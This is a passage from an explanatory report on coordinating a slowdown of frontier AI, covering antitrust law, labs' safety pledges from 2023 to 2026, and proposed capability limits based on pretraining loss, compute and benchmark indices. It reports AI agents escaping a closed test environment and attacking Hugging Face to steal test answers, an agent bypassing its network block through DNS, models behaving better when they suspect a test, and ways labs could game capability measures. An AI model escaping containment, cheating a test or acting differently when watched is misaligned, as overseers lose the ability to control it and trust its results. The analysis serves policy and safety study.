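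Felstead (2025) makes the best case for change in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. He argues that legal uncertainty discourages companies from cooperating even in ways that a court would probably allow, including joint safety testing and information sharing. Yet he opposes a general exemption, as did nearly all of the experts the Chamber polled. Most of those experts preferred official guidance, which the agencies can revise more easily than Congress can amend a law. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts, so its poll is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

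An antitrust exemption for safety testing and incident reports seems easy to justify, but companies probably need that one least. They most need an exemption for a binding cap, which also carries the greatest risk of an ordinary cartel. If Congress ever granted one for a cap, it would have good reason to require government supervision and an expiry date, and to leave any discussion of prices outside the exemption.

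### The lawful routes

A company acting alone can delay its own model for as long as it likes, because section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. Volvo, for example, did not need permission to limit its cars to 180 km/h. But Felstead notes that a company that pauses alone mostly changes who is in the lead.

A conditional pledge of restraint, which lapses if rivals do not match it, is legally riskier than an unconditional one. In 2004 the head of Valassis, an American publisher of newspaper coupons, told analysts on a public call how his company would end a price war if its only major rival cooperated. The FTC charged Valassis with inviting collusion, although it did not claim that the rival had accepted, and Valassis settled. An AI company's promise to slow down if others do has a similar form, although it concerns safety rather than prices.

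Companies could try to set a cap through a standards body. Competitors regularly agree on technical standards this way, and courts usually apply the rule of reason if the process is fair. A 2004 law also protects standards bodies from automatic condemnation and, if they notify the government, from triple damages, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

Those companies can still abuse the process. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit, who said plastic conduit was a fire hazard, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving it. The proposal to approve it lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that a company could be liable for packing the meeting, even though it had followed the association's rules. An AI standards body would therefore face less legal risk if independent experts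 held most of the votes. It would also face less risk if it wrote a test and let each company choose how to use it than if it set a date before which nobody could release a better model.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme between a standard and a pact. Outside evaluators test each model for dangerous capabilities. If one fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks the legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and high if they all promise to. If each instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's product. A duty to notify rivals, outside checks and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but they also make it easier for a plaintiff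 to prove that an agreement exists.

Before acting, a group of companies can describe its plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested that the agencies could promise in new guidelines to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

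Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing arrangements already give AI companies more room to coordinate than talk of a waiver suggests. But a letter from the Justice Department does not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' case. The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against competition lawsuits, including private ones. But an administration that calls the companies' request moat-digging is unlikely to use the Act to approve a slowdown.

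**Passing a law.** Companies that obey a legal limit are not conspiring, so Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one in the near future. Companies can also lobby together for such a law. The Supreme Court has protected joint campaigns for new laws since 1961, even when the companies hope to hurt a competitor. The subscribers suing the AI companies say they do not object to such lobbying.

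Amodei took this route in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would include outside testing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way to govern the overall pace of progress. Such a law would also bind American outsiders, but the companies would no longer set the limit themselves.

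## What AI companies have pledged to limit since 2023

Between July 2023 and November 2026, the leading AI companies made four joint sets of safety promises, two to the White House and two at international meetings. The promises mostly covered testing, security and audits, and none set a common limit on how capable a model may be.

AI companies' statements about restraint differ in how firmly they commit the company. Saying that the industry ought to slow down commits a company to nothing. A conditional pledge lapses or loosens if a rival does not show the same restraint, while a firm commitment holds whatever rivals do. A company can also stop a training run or withhold a model without promising anything.

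### Promises about safeguards

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They agreed to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks. Eight more, among them Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, made similar commitments that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. The commitments were firm but carried no penalty, and they did not limit what a company could build once it had done the tests.

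*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17 per cent, and 11 scored zero. A company with good reasons to keep its security secret would also score badly, so the zeros do not prove that the models were easy to steal, only that rivals and the public could not tell whether they were.

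In *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, OpenAI's leaders had suggested something closer to a cap, an agreed limit on how much the capability of the most advanced models could grow each year. They also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted they did not yet know how to arrange this.

AI companies wrote their own rules, starting with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that December. Both sorted models by how much harm they could do and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company was supposed to stop. These rules limit capability only relative to safeguards, so a company can raise the limit by improving its safeguards, and it decides for itself whether they are good enough.

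At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. This was the strongest wording in any of the joint promises, but each company chose its own threshold.

The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by February 2025. By the end of that year, the number of signatories had grown to 20, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing details of the safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

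### Pledges that depend on rivals

Both Anthropic and OpenAI soon allowed themselves to relax their commitments if a competitor was less careful. In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the risk and press the American government to regulate.

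OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Smith & Wesson's agreement, by contrast, required the company to match stricter terms if enough other gun makers accepted them. The AI companies' clauses let them loosen their limits if a rival does, but do not require them to match a rival's stricter limits.

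The hypothetical profits from the earlier example help explain why a conditional pledge is appealing. A firm earned 10 per period if both firms held back, 6 if both raced, 3 if it held back alone and 15 if it raced alone, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose its rival will either hold back as long as it sees the firm doing so or race regardless, and the firm needs one period to find out which.

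| The firm's choice | Rival returns restraint | Rival races regardless |
|---|---|---|
| **Race from the start** | 69 | 60 |
| **Pledge conditionally** | 100 | 57 |
| **Promise unconditionally** | 100 | 30 |

If its rival races, the firm loses 3 by making the conditional pledge and 30 by making the unconditional promise. The conditional pledge is therefore worth making if the firm sees at least a 9 per cent chance that its rival will reciprocate, while the unconditional promise is worth making only if that chance is at least 49 per cent.

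Companies risk little by making conditional pledges, because such pledges are easy to escape. If a lab has five rivals and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do so is 33 per cent. One careless company can free all the others from their pledges. OpenAI's promise to check the facts and announce any change offers some protection against loosening its limits by mistake, though OpenAI would do the checking.

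Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready. Time reported that the new policy committed Anthropic to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. The company would delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead.

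A rule that applies only to the leading company never requires the company in second place to stop. If every lab adopted such a rule, it would bind at most one of them at a time, and in a close race each lab could reasonably doubt that it was the leader.

### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

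OpenAI's plan that month was more general. The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn* quotes OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist as writing that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". The company's *Built for broad benefit* calls for powerful systems to remain subject to human control. Both companies had said what ought to happen, but neither had promised to slow down.

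An accident in July then made the subject more urgent. Thousands of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a hacking test OpenAI had set them. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and paused training for two weeks.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

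The signatories also disagreed about what should happen next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a smaller lab, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government intervened. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". The signatories agreed more easily on wanting a way to slow down than on when to use it, and their signatures did not bind their employers.

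OpenAI made a more definite promise on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs wrote that the company would "slow or stop the development or deployment of systems we cannot sufficiently safeguard", as its own framework required. He also said that OpenAI would start building voluntary industry standards with other labs, with or without government support, and that these should cover when to slow or stop development.

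Some politicians doubted that companies meant what they said. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, on technology firms that say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. In his post, Lehane listed independent audits in Massachusetts among the measures OpenAI supported, and said the company had changed its mind about some other bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. Bores and Lehane could both be right if OpenAI had also changed its position on audits.

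The Trump administration did not want any slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that "we can't pause" because China would not.

### Amodei's three steps

In his 12 September essay, Amodei argued that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He said researchers could now use an extra year or two to study how models misbehave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, behaving like those that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet.

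The essay proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first. In that step, Anthropic would give outside evaluators, from a group such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's so they could check whether the company kept its safety promises. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

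Anthropic had therefore firmly committed to being monitored, but not to slowing down. Evaluators inside a company could detect sooner that it had broken a limit, but until companies agree on one, they can check only whether the company keeps its own promises.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement among competing labs but noted that other forces were still pushing for faster development. Their approval did not commit either man's company to a particular limit.

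In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf added that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public" (the company went public in November).

Karpf objected mainly to the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replied that banks tolerate supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. He also expected evaluators to envy the people they were watching, whose salaries start at around $400,000, and eventually to apply for jobs at Anthropic. He quoted another critic's view that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

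Karpf's point about authority is strong, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors. He is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei's essay also calls for governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. But a law making rivals do what Anthropic already does would burden Anthropic the least, which supports Karpf's complaint about self-interest.

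The labs attribute their behaviour to competition. The July signatories wrote that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone, and experts told Nolan that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that holds them all to the same rules at once. The railways faced the same prisoner's dilemma. Competition is a fair reason not to stop for ever while others continue. It is a weaker reason for a company not to publish the limit it would accept if the others accepted it too, though the risk of a competition lawsuit may discourage doing so.

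### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI's second pause in training frontier models was the most substantial act of restraint by a frontier lab in 2026. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that turns website names into numerical addresses. The Beijing business paper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reported that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later.

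The incident was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but it came after OpenAI had announced several improvements to its test environments in August. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its newest generation of models, evaluating them, and running them with access to tools. A member of its safety staff wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped" (inference is the ordinary running of a trained model). *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further by attacking it.

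The pause delayed OpenAI's work on future models but did not affect ChatGPT or the models it sold to other businesses. Four days after the announcement, the company unveiled many new products, including a personal assistant, at its annual developer event.

The pause probably lasted about a month. On 23 October OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes its new defences and includes a section on resuming frontier training. OpenAI later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but does not seem to have published a figure. The company abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped and planned to start a new one, with more measures to keep the model on task.

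Anthropic took smaller steps after similar incidents. 北京商报 reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training.

OpenAI paused training to fix its failure to contain its own models. It decided what to pause and when to resume without involving its rivals. It also had selfish reasons to stop, since its agents had already broken into other organisations' systems and another attack could have brought lawsuits or new laws. The pause shows that a leading lab can stop training for weeks and survive, but not that it would stop for a limit it privately thought unnecessary, or for long enough to let a rival overtake it.

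OpenAI's framework may have required the pause. In it, OpenAI had pledged to halt development at the "critical" level until it had better controls. After the July attack, several outside experts told Fortune that the models might have reached that level. OpenAI did not confirm this at the time, but it titled its September announcement "Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities".

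### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The name is misleading because Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to systems that are smarter than people (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

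The text takes up about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
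3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it created no new legal requirement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

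The accord uses an outside auditor, which makes it stronger on paper than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, which originally let firms assess their own progress. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, so rivals might not learn that a company had broken its commitments. Nvidia's signature might have mattered more if the accord had covered chip sales, because a supplier can refuse to sell to a company that breaks its commitments.

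Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its agents began breaking into other organisations' systems. The fourth layer is supposed to prevent that kind of failure. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

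### The Paris Call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, obtained a broader declaration, the Paris Call, on 9 November. Developers who signed it promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, even during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", wording that lets a company decide that a test is inappropriate.

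Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), in its strictest passage, commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This adds to companies' existing obligations only where governments have recommended the standards without making them law, and the declaration sets no penalty for breaking the promise. Signatories also agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format, which would make models easier to compare and any future limit easier to check.

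Sources disagree about who signed. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. The Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral.

Google and Meta had signed Trump's accord but did not sign the Paris Call, and neither the United States nor China joined it. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call was too weak. The Call set no shared limit on risk, so a company could keep every promise in it and still build a model of any risk level, provided it disclosed the risk and could switch the model off.

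### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

Three weeks later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closest to proposing a real performance cap. They asked labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as the common measure.

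They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that "this is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". They wanted shared rules so that cautious labs would not fall behind, and cited OpenAI's September pause as an example of the disadvantage of caution.

According to Constantin (2026), OpenAI wants to limit how much smarter than people AI can get. It said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. It did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

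The German, Japanese and American speed and power caps all specified a number from the start. A number near the level of today's best models would probably be the easiest to accept, as 280 PS was for Japanese carmakers. Members are also less tempted to break a limit that loosens over time than a permanent one, since a lab that waits can expect to move ahead within the rules. But someone has to decide when the safeguards are good enough to loosen the limit, and every lab close to it will want it loosened.

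### Which promises bound anyone

| Date | Step | Kind | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First White House commitments | Firm commitment to tests and security | Bad publicity |
| 2024 | Seoul commitments | Firm commitment to thresholds each company chooses | Bad publicity |
| 2024–25 | Clauses on less careful rivals | Conditional pledge | The company judges for itself |
| June–July 2026 | Anthropic's call, OpenAI's plan, employees' statement | Statement | Nothing to break |
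| July and September 2026 | OpenAI's training pauses | Action | Does not apply |
| 12 September 2026 | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Firm commitment by one company | Evaluators may notice, but cannot punish |
| 12 September 2026 | Joint limits on the rate of progress | Statement | Nothing to break |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Firm commitment to controls and audits | "Morally binding" |
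| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Firm commitment, with exceptions for outside tests | No penalty |
| 30 November 2026 | Evolving limits on capability | Statement | Nothing to break yet |

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gave the companies' own safety frameworks some legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A company may still change its framework, even to weaken its commitments, if it publishes and explains the change.

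No lab appears to have given up a release or a training run because of a limit shared with its rivals, since no such limit has existed. Labs have held back on their own judgment. OpenAI abandoned its September run, and after the July attack it locked away a research prototype it had never meant to release. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because the model was so good at hacking, though by June the company was selling a model of the same class with added safeguards.

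The American government has delayed releases that companies wanted to make. Nolan reported that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in the summer of 2026. Officials also made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict who could use it.

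## Measuring and checking a limit on AI capability

OpenAI took the measure in its 30 November proposal, perplexity, from an essay that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier.

Pachocki's measure covers only pretraining, the first of the two main stages in which large language models learn. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge amount of text. The measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming and is rewarded for good results.

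### Loss and perplexity

To measure pretraining loss, researchers run the model on text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

**loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)**

N is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

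**perplexity = e^loss**

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 50, 90 and 20 per cent to three correct tokens. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.11 and 1.61. Their average, the loss, is 0.80, which gives a perplexity of 2.23. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if choosing between 2.23 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible values.

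Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, gives OpenAI's perplexity scores as roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for the latest models, but perplexity cannot be below 1. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe the same data as log-perplexity, which is another name for loss. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, and a loss of 0.8 to about 2.2.

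Better models have lower loss, so a cap on capability would set a minimum loss. A lab that wanted to cheat would try to make its model look worse at prediction than it was, as Japanese carmakers did when they declared less horsepower than their engines produced.

### Pachocki's case for common limits

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other training methods mostly use what the model has already learned. If so, a fall in the model's prediction error (its loss) gives early warning of new abilities, including some that nobody has thought to test.

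Loss also has practical advantages, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Ordinary tests stop being useful once every model gets nearly full marks, while loss can keep falling. A lab can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects today's methods of checking models to work less well by then, including monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He proposed that labs commit not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Like the later proposal, his essay gave no number for the first limit.

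OpenAI may soon reach the range he described. Cotra and Denain estimate that its loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the recent rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with nearly a year and a half at the earlier rate. These times are rough because the recent rate is based on only a few models.

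The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the acceleration was partly an artefact of the measurement, because OpenAI had tested its models on a small amount of its own code, and recent models train more heavily on code. Research on openly available models suggests that the choice of test text matters little, but nobody outside OpenAI has repeated the test on its models.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four problems that Pachocki himself identified with the proposal. Labs' loss figures are hard to compare, loss is not tied to tests that could guide action, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

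The second problem makes it hard to choose a number, because a loss of 0.70 does not correspond to any known danger, whereas the Coast Guard knew what a jet ski could do at 65 mph. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

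### Why the labs' losses cannot be compared

Companies test their models on different texts and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 100 for each. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 130, the first model has a loss of 1.00 and the second has a loss of 0.77.

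Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit set on loss per token. The companies' published figures differ even more because they were also measured on different texts. Claude 1, released in March 2023, had a loss of 0.313. A minimum loss of 0.70 would therefore have ruled out every Claude model Anthropic has sold, while OpenAI's best models would still have been allowed.

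A third party could solve much of this problem by giving every model the same text and dividing each model's total prediction loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* makes a similar correction for 19 models whose weights are public, and gets much the same results with code, web pages and other text. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily build a shared dataset. The dataset would have to stay secret, because a lab that knew the text could train its model to predict it badly.

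### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. It misses gains from reinforcement learning, companies can shift it through technical choices, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

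Kaplan supported the first point with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The table lists his figures, as 机器之心 reported them, beside scores from the public index run by the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
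| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

The three Claude models improved by more than 10 points with almost no change in loss. A minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The public index shows the same pattern, so Kaplan's argument does not depend on Anthropic's own tests.

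A loss limit would miss some progress, since Ivanov found that models with the same loss still gained 6.9 points a year on the index, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If labs behaved the same way under a cap, they would progress roughly half as fast. They would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, though, so the cap might slow them less. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

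Kaplan's second objection is that a lab can raise its measured loss without making its final product worse. 机器之心 lists several methods he described, such as changing how training slows down at the end, adding other training goals, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers do not choose a model for its pretraining loss, so making that number look worse does the lab almost no commercial harm.

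Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example, a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but if it gives every Z a probability of zero, its loss on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would quickly notice this trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that had switched to predicting several tokens at once, because that might be a genuine improvement in training.

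Kaplan's third objection is more debatable. If a limit stopped labs from improving pretraining, they could train smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. He considers this more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to seek high scores instead of doing what its developers want. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a mistake in any of them could have this effect.

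As evidence, he published misbehaviour scores for four Claude models that had gone through the same later training. The score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it suspected a test. Four models from one company are too few to establish a general rule.

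Stronger pretraining also has risks. OpenAI found that as loss fell, models could do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepted this but argued that the monitoring models would improve too. He may be right that capping only pretraining is a mistake, but his evidence does not show that leaving pretraining uncapped would be safer than capping both stages.

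### Training compute

Governments have usually preferred to count compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 500 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. A company can calculate this before training starts, and the calculation doesn't require an agreed definition of intelligence.

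Compute is becoming a poor guide to capability. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could stay within a fixed compute limit next year and still train a model that would take about six times the limit today.

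The disclosure does not show that every frontier model falls below the threshold. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed it. But the figures include reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold simply by leaving out that later stage.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. A lower threshold would cover more models, but better algorithms would eventually weaken it too.

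A company could also get around a compute limit by splitting work across several training runs or using a large model to write training data for a smaller one. The rule would have to specify which of these operations count toward the limit. Outsiders can estimate compute from a company's chips and electricity use, but they cannot easily see how much went into one model. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute.

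### Capability indices

A capability index measures what the finished model can do, so it includes gains from both stages of training. Epoch AI fits a curve for each test that relates a model's overall capability to its expected score:

**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))**

The number a measures how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent, one 10 points above it scores 73 per cent, and one 20 points above it scores 88 per cent. Epoch AI fits many models and tests together, so it can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other results connect them.

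The index measures progress that is not reflected in loss. Epoch AI found that the top score on the index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

But its precision is limited. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. That is nearly 7 points, or about half a year of progress at 14 points a year. If the cap were 156, nobody could be confident whether the model had exceeded it.

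An overall score can also hide strength in a particular field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The software score might matter more for a cap meant to prevent AI from taking over AI research.

Kaplan thinks an index is harder to cheat on than loss because a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. A company could also lower its score by giving the model too little time to reason during the test. The public score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, comes from a version with a large thinking allowance. Any rule would therefore need to specify the test conditions, as the Coast Guard did when it set the weight of a jet-ski rider.

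The companies would also need to use the same tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that Anthropic's index includes internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with public ones. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 174.6 on Anthropic's version and 164 on the public one. An outsider can test any model on sale, but needs the company's permission to test an unreleased one.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

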